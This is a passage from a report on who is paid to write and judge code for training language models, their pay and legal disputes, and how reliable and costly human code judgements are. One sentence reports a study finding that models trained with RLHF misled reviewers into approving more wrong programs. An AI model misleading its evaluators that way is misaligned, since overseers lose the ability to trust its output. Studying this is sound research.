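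The same explanation fits InstructGPT's answer about the list C, since GPT-3 could already answer the question half the time. The abilities of text-davinci-002 are much harder to explain. Its base model was trained on more code than the original GPT-3, and it had further training on demonstrations and rated answers, an unknown share of which were about programs. We would need to test these changes one at a time to know how much each contributed. OpenAI's documentation describes text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 as similar in capability, even though only text-davinci-003 was trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning was not the main source of their abilities, but the evidence is a one-line product description that gives no measurements and does not mention coding in particular.

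Human judgement of code can still be useful for training. Written feedback improved CodeGen-Mono, but the annotators who wrote it could read code, and the researchers tested their corrections. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, had chosen their first raters for their writing and their handling of sensitive subjects.

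## Who was hired to write and judge code, and on what terms

In 2022, according to press reports, OpenAI also began looking for people who could program. By then, researchers had been paying people to work on code for several years, mainly crowdworkers paid per task, students, freelancers paid by the hour, and contract programmers supplied by an agency. The arrangement affects who applies, how closely anyone checks the work, and who loses money when the buyer discards some of it.

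### Crowdworkers paid per task

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, buyers, called requesters, post tasks with a fixed reward for each. Anyone who meets the requester's conditions can accept a task. These conditions usually concern the worker's location or record on the site, such as the share of earlier tasks that requesters approved. A requester who needs programmers has to add a test, as Casalnuovo's and Adriano's teams did. The requester then either approves the submitted work and pays for it, or rejects it and pays nothing.

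Task rewards alone don't show hourly pay, so Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, tracked working time with a browser extension that workers chose to install. It logged when each person accepted, submitted or gave up a task. The records cover 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers from September 2014 to January 2017. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour, the mean was $3.13, and only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The median rose to about $2 when the researchers counted overlapping tasks and short gaps differently. None of the work categories they analysed was programming, so people who could read code may have earned more.

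Unpaid time accounts for much of the gap between the rewards and the earnings. Suppose a worker completes a 50-cent task in five minutes, a rate of $6 an hour. She then spends five minutes on another task but gives up because the instructions make no sense. She has now earned 50 cents in ten minutes, or $3 an hour. Two minutes of searching for the next task lower the rate to $2.50.

Workers abandoned 13% of the tasks they accepted, but these took up nearly a third of the recorded hours. The median abandoned task lasted 28 seconds, while the mean was over six minutes. Some of that time was probably not work, because a worker can accept a task and leave it open, so the estimates of hourly earnings may be somewhat low.

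Rejection directly cost workers much less, since requesters rejected only 0.6% of the tasks whose outcome the researchers knew. But a rejection also lowers a worker's approval rate, which can disqualify them from later tasks. Hara and colleagues suggested that workers might abandon tasks they were unsure of to avoid that risk. If so, the threat of rejection accounts for some of the hours lost to abandoned tasks.

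Requesters paid $11.58 an hour on average, counting each requester once. The typical worker earned far less because a few requesters posted huge numbers of low-paid tasks. Casalnuovo and colleagues paid $12 an hour for comparing lines of Java, which was close to the requester average and almost seven times what the median worker earned. Their rate did not count time workers spent looking for the survey.

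Judging content also tended to pay more than creating it. Median pay was $8.94 an hour for tasks such as rating an article or evaluating a video, and $1.26 an hour for creating content, much of which was transcription. Tasks that required a qualification paid only slightly more than those that did not, with medians of $2.63 and $2.45 an hour.

Payment per task rewards speed. A worker who takes twice as long to find a bug earns half as much per hour, and one who decides after ten minutes that she cannot tell whether the code is right may earn nothing for saying so. Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers similarly kept their conversations short. Requesters cannot watch people work, so they collect many answers to each question. This works well for short items that a person can judge at a glance but badly for long programs.

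### Students

University researchers can recruit students in person and use enrollment in a computer science course as a rough test of skill. Buse and Weimer paid students a flat sum for their readability ratings, so careless ratings would harm the study without reducing the students' pay. Students who won't benefit from further tasks also have no approval record to protect.

Spider was more like a job, with roughly 90 hours of work per student. That is enough time to learn shared rules, such as Spider's rule on equivalent SQL patterns. But students have taken similar courses, and few have maintained a large program for years, so their data can be consistent because of habits that professional programmers don't share.

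Companies recruit students as well. DataAnnotation, an online platform that pays people to check the output of AI models, seeks advanced computer science students for ten or more hours a week, alongside engineers with at least two years' experience. The legal status of such workers is disputed. *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, July 2026) reported a lawsuit in a California federal court alleging that a company that recruits people to train AI models treated thousands of college students and other workers as independent contractors while controlling their assignments, pay and methods.

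### Freelancers paid by the hour

Researchers who hire five or ten freelancers can choose them individually and read their early work. The NL2Bash team and Eberhart and colleagues both hired groups of this size through Upwork.

A buyer who pays by the hour pays even for work that is later rejected. Cleaning scripts discarded about a quarter of the pairs collected for NL2Bash, for example. A Mechanical Turk requester could have refused to pay for those pairs.

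A freelancer paid by the hour can also spend 40 minutes on a difficult program without losing money, so hourly pay is better suited to explanations and corrections. But in a small group of, say, ten people who contribute equally, one person's taste in names or comments affects a tenth of the examples, and the buyer may not have a second opinion on any of them.

### Programmers supplied by agencies

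An agency finds and tests programmers, signs contracts with them and charges the client, which lets a laboratory hire hundreds of people without recruiting them itself. The agency keeps part of the fee, so the client's price is a poor guide to a programmer's pay. Contrary Research, which publishes research on private companies, gives an example from Mercor, which later became a large supplier of AI training data but then provided developers for ordinary software work. Mercor's first client paid $500 a week for a developer, and Mercor kept roughly 30%. That left about $350, or $8.75 an hour for a 40-hour week.

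The laboratory's contract with the agency and the agency's contract with the programmer determine who pays for rejected work. Laboratories rarely publish either contract, so press reports are the main evidence of how OpenAI used contract programmers in 2022.

The most detailed account of this hiring is Semafor's *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* (January 2023). OpenAI had taken on about 1,000 remote contractors in the previous six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter. About 60% labelled data such as images and audio clips. The other 40%, roughly 400 people, were programmers creating data to teach OpenAI's models software engineering. OpenAI declined to comment on its hiring practices.

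Semafor also quoted an outsourcing agency's Spanish-language job advertisement for a Python developer for OpenAI. American companies were increasingly hiring engineers in Latin America at the time because wages were lower there and working hours overlapped with their own.

A software developer in South America said his screening was an unpaid five-hour coding test. For each assignment, he had to explain in written English how he would approach the problem, then write the solution. If he found a bug, he had to describe what was wrong and how to correct it, not just fix it.

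For the function that removes duplicates from a list, an applicant might first write that the program should go through the items in order and keep each one the first time it appears, and then write the code. If a draft used `list(set(items))`, the applicant would point out that it loses the order and suggest the dictionary version. Public code rarely includes such plans or explanations of bugs.

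The developer thought OpenAI most likely wanted to train a model on people's step-by-step reasoning. This was one applicant's guess. OpenAI had neither hired him nor turned him down when he spoke to Semafor, and the paid work may have differed from the test. The assignments he described are evidence that OpenAI wanted programmers to provide demonstrations and explanations of code, but they included no comparisons, so they don't show whether programmers also ranked the model's answers.

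Applicants were not paid for the test, though five hours of a programmer's time would have cost $150 at the $30 an hour that Eberhart and colleagues paid. Adriano and van der Hoek had paid people a dollar to take their much shorter test. A long unpaid test probably selects for patience and a need for work as well as for skill.

The dates make it hard to connect this hiring with ChatGPT. The six months before Semafor's report began in late July 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. Some of the programmers may have contributed to it, but if the hiring was at all evenly spread, others must have joined too late.

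### Turing's account of the same year

Turing, a staffing company founded in 2018, places software engineers with clients as contractors. In August 2024, Semafor published chief executive Jonathan Siddharth's account of a meeting at OpenAI in early 2022. He expected to offer engineers for ordinary projects, but the researchers wanted data. They had found that adding computer code to GPT-3's training data improved its ability to reason, and they wanted as much good code as they could get. They asked whether he could assemble a large group of programmers to produce training data for GPT-4 by completing specific software-engineering tasks. Siddharth remembered the demand as a "crazy high spike" in quantity and speed.

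An unnamed former OpenAI employee told Semafor that Turing's work was important to the leap in performance the public saw in ChatGPT. The other people quoted have a commercial interest in the story. Siddharth sells this kind of data to nearly every major developer of large models. Adam D'Angelo, who praised the company's change of business, is a Turing investor and OpenAI board member, though he had no part in the meeting.

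Siddharth and his company have given different accounts of which OpenAI model the data was for. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI wanted help teaching GPT-3 to code and use tools, and that ChatGPT came out a few months later with its coding ability "powered by Turing's data". Turing's company history mentions coding data for ChatGPT. Semafor reported that the data was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI could have bought data for one model and used it for several, so these accounts may all be partly true.

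The claim in Fortune is still too strong. Codex could already write working programs in 2021, before the meeting, and OpenAI had trained the GPT-3.5 models partly on code. Turing's programmers may have improved how well ChatGPT wrote and explained programs, but much of its knowledge of programming must have come from code that nobody had commissioned.

The two Semafor reports differ on the skill of the people hired. According to the 2023 report, the contractors used by OpenAI and other companies around the world typically lack computer science degrees and advanced coding knowledge, but they are good at writing the basic code OpenAI hopes to automate. Turing, by contrast, said it specialized in finding high-quality engineers.

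Semafor gave no source for its remark, which covers several companies and perhaps some contractors who were not programmers. Turing has an obvious reason to praise its engineers. The reports may also describe different people, since neither links Turing to the 1,000 contractors. The South American developer's test would have suited a competent programmer who wrote clear English, and may not have required an expert. If many of the 400 programmers were competent but not expert, their data would have covered common tasks well but helped little with large or unusual systems.

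Neither report gives the programmers' pay. The reports also don't describe how OpenAI or the agencies supervised the programmers, or what happened to answers that reviewers rejected.

### Coding work after ChatGPT

Efrati reported in *The Startup Fueling OpenAI and Anthropic's Coding Race* that Google managers also asked Siddharth whether Turing's programmers could make Google's AI better at coding. One reason for the interest was the belief that models that code well are also better at answering questions unrelated to software. OpenAI's researchers had told Siddharth much the same. Turing later hired specialists in other fields to write long exchanges of questions and answers. An expert might ask a question about a molecule, answer it, and continue for about ten rounds.

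Scale AI began with large numbers of people labelling text and images, then gradually brought in better-paid contractors with advanced degrees. An unnamed person told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI nevertheless turned increasingly to newer suppliers such as Mercor. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reported that Mercor pays around 30,000 people by the hour, including lawyers, doctors and cooks. It gave valuations of $10 billion for Mercor, $25 billion for Surge AI and $2.2 billion for Turing.

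These platforms' recruitment pages describe how people judge code more clearly than the reports from 2022 do. *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, from Scale's platform Outlier, offers work writing and answering questions about software engineering and reviewing AI-generated code in languages such as Python and JavaScript. DataAnnotation asks reviewers to find faults such as programs that send a database a separate query for every item when one query would do. Such a program returns the right answer and can pass an ordinary unit test, so an experienced reader may be the first to notice that it will be slow.

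The published rates for this work are well above the Mechanical Turk baseline, but they are different kinds of figures:

| Work | Pay per hour | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks on Mechanical Turk, 2014–2017 | $1.77 (median worker) | Logs that Hara and colleagues collected |
| Choosing between lines of Java, Mechanical Turk | $12 | Casalnuovo and colleagues' estimate of the time needed |
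| Marking comments in C and C++ code, Upwork | About $30 | Rate that Eberhart and colleagues paid |
| Explaining and correcting faulty Python, Surge AI | About $51 | $23 for an average of 27 minutes, as Chen and Scheurer's team reported |
| AI training tasks, Outlier | $25–40 | Promise to recruits, as alleged in a lawsuit |
| Specialist work including coding in Spanish, Outlier | $30–50 | Listings that AFP described |

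Another page, Outlier's *Coding Expertise Sought for AI Training*, lists an average of only $16.25 an hour plus incentives, but it appears to be a test page and may never have been a real offer. It states that rates vary with expertise and project, and that most people work five to ten hours a week.

Advertised rates also leave out unpaid time, as rewards on Mechanical Turk do. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, nearly all of whom wrote prompts or evaluated answers for language models. It describes reduced pay for work that runs over time. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and an advocacy group on data workers in the United States, covers unpaid training, waiting for work and suddenly losing access to work. Neither source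 is specifically about programmers.

DataAnnotation's own totals suggest that much of the work is casual. The company claims to have paid over $150 million to more than 100,000 annotators for more than 120 million annotations. If these rough figures are right, the average is about $1,500 per person over the platform's whole history, and $1.25 per annotation. Most annotators cannot have earned a living from the work, though a few may.

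Time limits can turn hourly pay into payment per task. Suppose a platform offers $30 an hour for reviewing a program but stops paying after 30 minutes. A reviewer who needs an hour to find a bug receives $15, while one who approves the program after a quick look can move on to the next. The buyer gets a predictable cost per item, but the reviewers who check most carefully earn the least per hour.

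Reviewers can also save time by asking an AI model for the answer. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, September 2026) reported that contractors on ChatGPT projects had lost their places after using AI to complete evaluation tasks. Internal rules forbade tools such as ChatGPT and Grammarly, and software that claims to detect AI writing. If a contractor pastes in a model's comparison of two programs, the developer gets model output instead of the human judgement it paid for. Training on that output could reinforce mistakes that models already make.

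### Disputes over employment status

Most of these companies treat the people who produce their data as independent contractors. In California, where several of the companies have their headquarters, employees are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime pay, breaks and repayment of their expenses, while contractors are not. Under the state's ABC test, a worker is presumed to be an employee unless the company can prove that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work.

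A company that sells training data has reasons to write detailed instructions, check the results and remove people who don't follow the instructions, because its clients want many people to apply the same standard to the same kind of program. But the more closely it controls how people work, the harder it becomes to argue under the test that they are independent.

Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued Scale in San Francisco in December 2024. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), he alleged that Scale had promised $25 to $40 an hour through Outlier and then cut or refused payment when projects ran past their time limits. He also alleged that monitoring software took screenshots of workers' computers and that Scale moved people to lower-paid projects without notice.

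Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle them. The court has given preliminary approval, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees. The settlement covers people who lived in California while they worked for Scale or two related firms between December 2020 and February 2026. In a class action, a court normally has to give final approval before anyone receives money.

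King & Siegel take the settlement as a sign that Scale would have struggled to pass the ABC test. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial, and Scale did not admit liability. No court decided whether the workers were employees. People who did the same work from Latin America or Eastern Europe get nothing from the agreement.

Another former worker, a full-time employee, sued Scale and the staffing firm HireArt in 2025. According to Gazetteer SF, she alleged that the time-tracking software left out meetings and phone calls and that she had no meal or rest breaks. If she is right, formal employment did not prevent unpaid time.

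The US Department of Labor had meanwhile spent nearly a year examining Scale's pay and working conditions under federal law. It dropped the inquiry in May 2025, according to Verdict's *US Labor Department ends fair pay probe into Scale AI*, which cites other news reports. That did not decide the McKinney claim, which falls under California's stricter test, and the case continued.

That same month, a worker brought a similar case against Surge AI in a California state court. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reported the allegation that Surge had deliberately classified its annotators as contractors and gained a "major windfall in labor costs". The annotators worked on projects for clients including Meta and OpenAI. *AI Taskers and Trainers*, a page by Clarkson Law Firm, which brought the case, adds claims for unpaid training and expenses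 and lists no outcome. The available accounts come largely from the workers' side.

By early 2026, Mercor had faced three class actions in seven months over its use of contractors, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, which cites New York Magazine. In November 2025, workers accused the company of ending their project and then offering them another at a much lower hourly rate, so an advertised rate may last only as long as the project.

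People have since also sued Mercor over a data breach. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) counted at least seven such cases in April 2026, involving recordings of job interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. Some plaintiffs alleged that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor, responding to the breach cases, said it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" and complied with all relevant laws. These cases raise different legal questions from those about employment status, but evidence of close monitoring could matter to both.

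The dispute over workers' status may also move out of the public courts. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, June 2026) reported that a startup supplying workers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had asked a federal judge in Texas to send a proposed class action to arbitration. The client list matches Mercor's, but that alone doesn't identify the company. A private arbitrator usually hears one worker's claim at a time, and the decision does not bind the courts in later cases.

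## How reliable and how costly human judgements of code are

The cost of a comparison depends on the judges' hourly pay, how long each judge takes, and how many judges review each pair. Developers ask for more than one judge because people often disagree about code. How much the extra judgements help depends on why the judges disagree.

### Why judges disagree

Suppose ten programmers compare the loop version of the function that removes duplicates with `list(set(items))`, which loses the items' order. A programmer who misses this bug may well prefer the shorter version. If two of the ten choose it for this reason, the reward model fits a score difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, in favour of the loop. If six do, the difference is ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4, and reinforcement learning rewards the faulty version. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues,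 2024) found that reviewers approved more wrong programs after a model had gone through RLHF.

Suppose the ten compare the loop with the dictionary version, and both work for the user's list. If their tastes split evenly, the reward model gives the two versions equal scores. If they split seven to three, training makes the majority's version more likely for every user, including those who share the minority's taste.

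Judges can also disagree because a request is unclear. Those who assume that the items are numbers may choose the dictionary version, while those who allow for lists have to reject it. The scores then depend on how many judges made each assumption, and users may make those assumptions in different proportions.

An agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. If every comparison had a right answer, and two judges each found it with probability a and made mistakes independently, they would agree a² + (1 − a)² of the time. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's workers and researchers would mean that each was right about three times in four. But if the comparisons were matters of taste, the 63% wouldn't measure accuracy at all.

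One way to find out why judges disagree is to give them more information. If they agree after seeing a failing test, someone had missed a bug. If they agree after the user clarifies the request, the request was unclear. Any disagreement that remains after both is mostly a matter of taste.

### What a careful comparison costs

In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, software developers took 7.8 minutes on average to judge a pair of Python programs. They took about nine minutes when judging efficiency or security and 6.8 when judging correctness. Three developers judged each pair, so a pair took 23.4 person-minutes. Of the 18 developers, two-thirds had computer science degrees and 95% had programmed for more than two years. Casalnuovo and colleagues had earlier allowed about 15 seconds for pairs of single lines of code with the same meaning.

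At this rate, 10,000 comparisons take 3,900 person-hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one programmer. The researchers priced the time at California's minimum wage, which gave $6.10 per pair. Rates that other research teams paid for work on code give higher totals:

| Hourly pay | 10,000 pairs, one judge each (1,300 hours) | 10,000 pairs, three judges each (3,900 hours) |
|---|---|---|
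| California's minimum wage | About $20,000 | About $61,000 |
| $30, as Eberhart and colleagues paid | $39,000 | $117,000 |
| $51, as Chen and Scheurer's team paid | About $66,000 | About $199,000 |

These totals leave out recruitment, screening and any agency's share. A collection of 10,000 comparisons is also small next to the roughly 162,000 used for Anthropic's first assistant. Judging that many comparisons of code, with three people on each, would take about 63,000 person-hours.

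### How often the developers were right

For most of the pairs, the researchers already knew from an automatic check which program was better. In 660 pairs, one program passed an extensive set of tests and the other failed. In 352, both programs worked but one needed fewer processor instructions. In the remaining 207, a static analyser, which searches code for known weaknesses without running it, had flagged one program and not the other.

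The researchers took the majority view of the three developers and counted an undecided pair as half right. This gave scores of 84.9% for correctness, 74.9% for efficiency and 59.7% for security. Taking the undecided pairs back out of the scores gives a clearer picture:

| Question | Right | Undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which program is correct? | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Which is faster? | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
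| Which is more secure? | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

The developers saw no difference between the programs in most of the security pairs, and when they did choose, they were right 87% of the time, so they rarely chose the insecure program. They chose more readily on efficiency but got a fifth of the pairs wrong. A reward model would learn little about security from pairs that the developers called equal, but it would learn some false lessons about speed.

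The developers' confidence was a poor indicator of unreliable judgements. None of them reported low confidence on any of the three questions, and they were "very" confident more often about security than about efficiency, possibly because they were sure that the two programs were equally safe.

Using three judges helps if they make different mistakes. If each has an 80% chance of being right and they err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But judges who read the same code under the same conditions often overlook the same thing. One task was to count the lower-case letters with odd character codes, and all three developers missed the words "lower-case". In another comparison, the developers had trouble telling two programs apart because they hadn't considered an input of zero, the only input on which one of the programs failed. A fourth judge with similar habits might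 not have helped in either case.

These pairs were also easier than those a laboratory would normally collect, because the researchers had left out pairs without a clear winner. They got a different result when they asked the three developers which of two model-written programs they would rather use. They started with 309 programming tasks and ended up with only 145 pairs on which the developers' choices did not conflict. The researchers noted that the two programs sometimes had different strengths, so the developers' choice was only one of several reasonable judgements.

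### Which results about models are out of date

The same researchers tested language models from 2024 on these questions. The developers were better than every model at picking the correct program; the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 68.9%. The best models did somewhat better than the developers on efficiency and far better on security, where one scored 99.5%. The researchers estimated that judging a pair with Llama 3.1 405B cost about a hundredth as much as paying three developers. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the cost comparison is out of date and the developers may no longer lead on correctness.

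Even in 2024, the scores were an imperfect measure of how well models read code. In the correctness pairs, a person had written every correct program and a model had written every wrong one. Language models tend to favour text like their own, which may have lowered their scores on these pairs. In the security pairs, GPT-4o had written every safe version, so the same tendency may have raised their scores.

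The paper mainly proposed CodeFavor, a way to train smaller models to judge code without paying for comparisons. The researchers collected changes that programmers had made to public code and had a larger model explain each one. The larger model then discarded the unclear changes and rewrote the rest as pairs, with the later version counted as better. The researchers also had a small model write programs and a larger one criticise and revise them. The best resulting judge averaged 77.7% over the three questions, compared with 73.2% for the developers. Most of this advantage came from the security pairs that the developers had called equal. On correctness, the same judge scored only 58.8%.

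One CodeFavor experiment tested how the wording of the question affects judgements of code. The trained judge models normally received a criterion, such as security, along with each pair of programs. When the researchers left out the criterion for the same programs, two of the models' accuracy on the security pairs fell from 95.2% to 82.6% and from 91.8% to 73.9%. People may respond in the same way, though the researchers did not test this.

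### How much experts differ in taste

To measure taste in code, researchers have to make sure that judges notice the difference between two programs. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* did this by telling its annotators what the difference was. The programs in its 2,944 pairs differed in commenting, readability, modularity (how far the code is divided into separate functions) or complexity (how quickly the time or memory needed grows with the input). The annotators had computer science degrees and had passed a test of their ability to tell such versions apart.

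Annotators rated each pair of programs on a scale with no neutral point, from 0 (a strong preference for program A) to 5 (a strong preference for program B). Disagreement was the average difference between two annotators' ratings of the same pair. For example, one pair consisted of a Fibonacci function with few comments and the same function with many. One annotator strongly preferred the heavily commented version and rated the pair 5, while the other two rated it 1. The three differences are 4, 4 and 0, so the disagreement is 2.67.

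| What differed | Average disagreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Commenting | 1.93 |
| Modularity | 1.81 |
| Complexity | 1.67 |
| Readability | 1.49 |
| All pairs | 1.74 |

The annotators' disagreement about comments was about as large as chance would produce, since two people who each picked one of the six points at random would differ by 1.94 on average. The annotators may still have answered carefully, because a group split between people who always want comments and people who never do would disagree even more. The researchers deliberately left out the usual measures of agreement between annotators, since those suit questions that have a correct answer.

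Some of this disagreement may have been about the particular programs. A language model had written many of the more heavily commented versions. In the Fibonacci example, several of its comments only repeat the next line in English, as in "if n is 1, return 0". A programmer who generally likes comments could still dislike comments like these.

Some of the disagreement also came from missing context. In a separate survey, 25 programmers said that the importance of these qualities depended on the project, the company's requirements and personal habit. The researchers also examined 20 disagreements about complexity between the annotators and GPT-5, and found that GPT-5 and some of the annotators had relied on assumptions that the problem did not state. For instance, if one program is faster on typical inputs and the other on the worst possible input, which one is better depends on where the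 user will run it.

GPT-5's ratings had a similar distribution to the annotators', but on individual pairs they were 1.85 points away from the annotators' average, so they did not predict opinions about particular programs.

### Running both programs before voting

Letting judges run the code can help when they miss bugs. For *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a public website where users can do this. A user types a request, and two unnamed models each write a program. The site runs both and shows the results side by side, often as a working web page or game. It waits until both programs have finished, so that users don't favour the faster model. Users can try the programs and edit the code, then vote for A, B, a tie or "both bad". In five months the site collected about 14,000 conversations. The researchers kept 4,731 votes, all from conversations that had at least two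 requests and in which code had run.

To check the votes, two experts with more than five years of programming experience judged a random sample of 470 of these conversations without knowing how the users had voted. They ran all the programs and had up to ten minutes per comparison.

| Who is compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One expert and the original voters | 80.4% | 0.61 |
| The other expert and the original voters | 86.0% | 0.72 |
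| The two experts | 83.2% | 0.67 |

Kappa corrects the agreement rate for matches that would happen by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge kept the same overall share of votes for each option but cast them at random. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The published figures imply that p_e was about 50%. The second expert's agreement with the voters was thus 36 points above chance, out of a possible 50, which gives 0.72. A chance rate of 50% is what we would expect if nearly all the votes were for A or B, with few ties.

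The experts agreed with the voters about as often as with each other, so an original vote was roughly as dependable as an expert's. But some votes came from 15 volunteers with programming expertise, whom the researchers had recruited and given detailed guidelines, so the votes may be more dependable than those of ordinary visitors.

These rates are well above Anthropic's 63%, but we can't attribute the whole difference to running the code, because Zhuo and colleagues had no comparison group that voted without running it. Web design was the most common type of request, and a broken page is easier to notice than a mistake in a sorting function. In 72% of the recorded sessions with an interactive program, users also spent 30 seconds or less using it, which is long enough to see that a page looks right but seldom long enough to find a rare bug.

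The researchers also tested language models as judges, asking 15 of them to predict the users' votes with and without the programs' output, which could include screenshots. Thirteen predicted more accurately with the output. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. The other two, which are related models, did much worse, perhaps because they handled the screenshots badly. One of them fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The benefit was usually largest for diagrams and games, whose output is visual.

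The experts still sometimes disagreed after running the code. In many of these cases, both programs worked but differed in their error messages or in how they responded to the user. Two experts who try different buttons may therefore reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

### Combining labels for each line

Another remedy is to ask a narrower question and give more weight to reliable judges. Wong and Tan (2025), in *Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation*, had ten students, ranging from beginners to experts, mark each line of model-written programs as correct or wrong. The first 19 questions had known answers, which the researchers used to estimate the probability that a given student labels a line correctly.

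They then combined the labels with Bayes' rule. Each line starts with even odds of being correct. A "correct" label multiplies the odds by p / (1 − p), and a "wrong" label divides them by the same amount. Suppose a student with p = 0.9 calls a line wrong, and two students with p = 0.6 call it correct. The odds are

(1/9) × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.25

which is a probability of 20%. A simple majority would have accepted the line, but this method rejects it because the reliable student outweighs the other two.

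The rule assumes that the students make their mistakes independently. If three students with p = 0.8 all overlook the same bug, the rule gives odds of 64 to 1 that the faulty line is correct, and no one can detect the error from the labels.

The researchers used the share of lines judged correct as the reward for the whole program, so they did not have to train a reward model. This is a crude measure of whether a program works. Leaving out the word `not` in the loop version of the duplicates function makes one of its six lines wrong, so the function would still get a reward of 0.83 even though it always returns an empty list.

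The researchers used these rewards to fine-tune 17 open code models. On average, pass@1 rose by 0.2 percentage points on both HumanEval and MBPP. On HumanEval, that is a third of one problem out of 164. Only eight of the 17 models improved on HumanEval, and one fell from 20.2% to 19.4%. Wong and Tan acknowledged that they had little feedback, since the students judged programs for only 15 problems per model. They compared each model only with its original version, so the results don't show whether the weighting did better than a simple majority vote would have.

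### Critiques written by a model

A model can also help reviewers find bugs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write comments on faulty code. In one example, a function was supposed to open files only inside the directory `/safedir`, but ChatGPT's version only checked whether the file's path started with that text. CriticGPT's comment was that a directory with a similar name could get past the check, as `/safedir2` would. An ordinary test with one file inside the directory and one elsewhere would not have exposed this bug.

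For most of the training data, contractors edited ChatGPT's programs to insert subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then compared several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew the bug, they could tell whether a critique had found it. The researchers trained a reward model on these judgements and used it to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

To see how well people did without help, the researchers had other contractors from the pool that worked on ChatGPT review the altered programs. These reviewers reported a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. The researchers thought this was mainly because people wrote fewer comments, and then because they had gaps in their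 knowledge of particular libraries and some bugs were difficult.

The inserted bugs may have favoured CriticGPT, which had trained mostly on such bugs, so the researchers also used ChatGPT's own errors that an earlier reviewer had caught. Contractors preferred critiques of these errors written by models to those written by people in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in data that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT and that reviewers had rated "flawless", although most of those tasks did not involve code.

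Showing judges a description of a known bug made them agree more often about which critique was better. This suggests that some of their disagreement came from not knowing what was wrong with the program. Nobody tested whether the same description would also make people agree more often about which of two programs they preferred.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. An invented bug can lead a reviewer to reject a working program, so the reviewer has to check the critic's comments as well as the code. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or edit them, they wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT produced by itself. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reviewers with this help outperformed those without it 60% of the time.

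These results describe critics based on GPT-4, and newer models may find more bugs or invent fewer. OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was beginning to bring such critics into its own RLHF labelling. When a reviewer sees a critic's comments, her judgement partly reflects them, so a reward model trained on that judgement can pick up the critic's blind spots as well as hers.

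## How the early choices carried into later training

*Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) described a family of code models that Meta built on Llama 2, its general language model. The instruction data that people had helped produce for Llama 2 held few examples of code, and collecting more would have required professional developers, who need several minutes to judge a piece of code carefully. Partly because programmers are expensive, the researchers used unit tests instead to select their training examples.

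This is the clearest documented link between the cost of human work on code and a later method. In other cases, researchers cited the early work, reused its data, or did something similar with no evidence that they had borrowed the idea.

### Demonstrations without hired writers

Rozière and colleagues had Llama 2 write 62,000 interview-style programming questions, then removed duplicates, leaving about 52,000. For each question, the 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama wrote unit tests and ten Python solutions, and the researchers kept the first solution that passed. This gave about 14,000 examples, so roughly three in four questions produced no example.

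The same model wrote the tests and the solutions, so both could contain the same misunderstanding, as when a single MBPP worker wrote both. If the model wrongly treats sorting as part of removing duplicates, its tests will expect [1, 2, 3] and the faulty version with the set will pass. For *OpenCodeInstruct* (2025), a larger dataset of the same kind, researchers had a model write ten tests per solution, and solutions tended to pass either all or none. The researchers thought the many perfect scores could reflect a model's tendency to treat its own solutions as correct.

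The fine-tuned Code Llama models were also trained on Llama 2's general data, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the 14,000 examples. After fine-tuning, pass@1 on HumanEval rose from 36.0% to 42.7% for the 13-billion-parameter model but fell from 48.8% to 41.5% for the 34-billion-parameter model.

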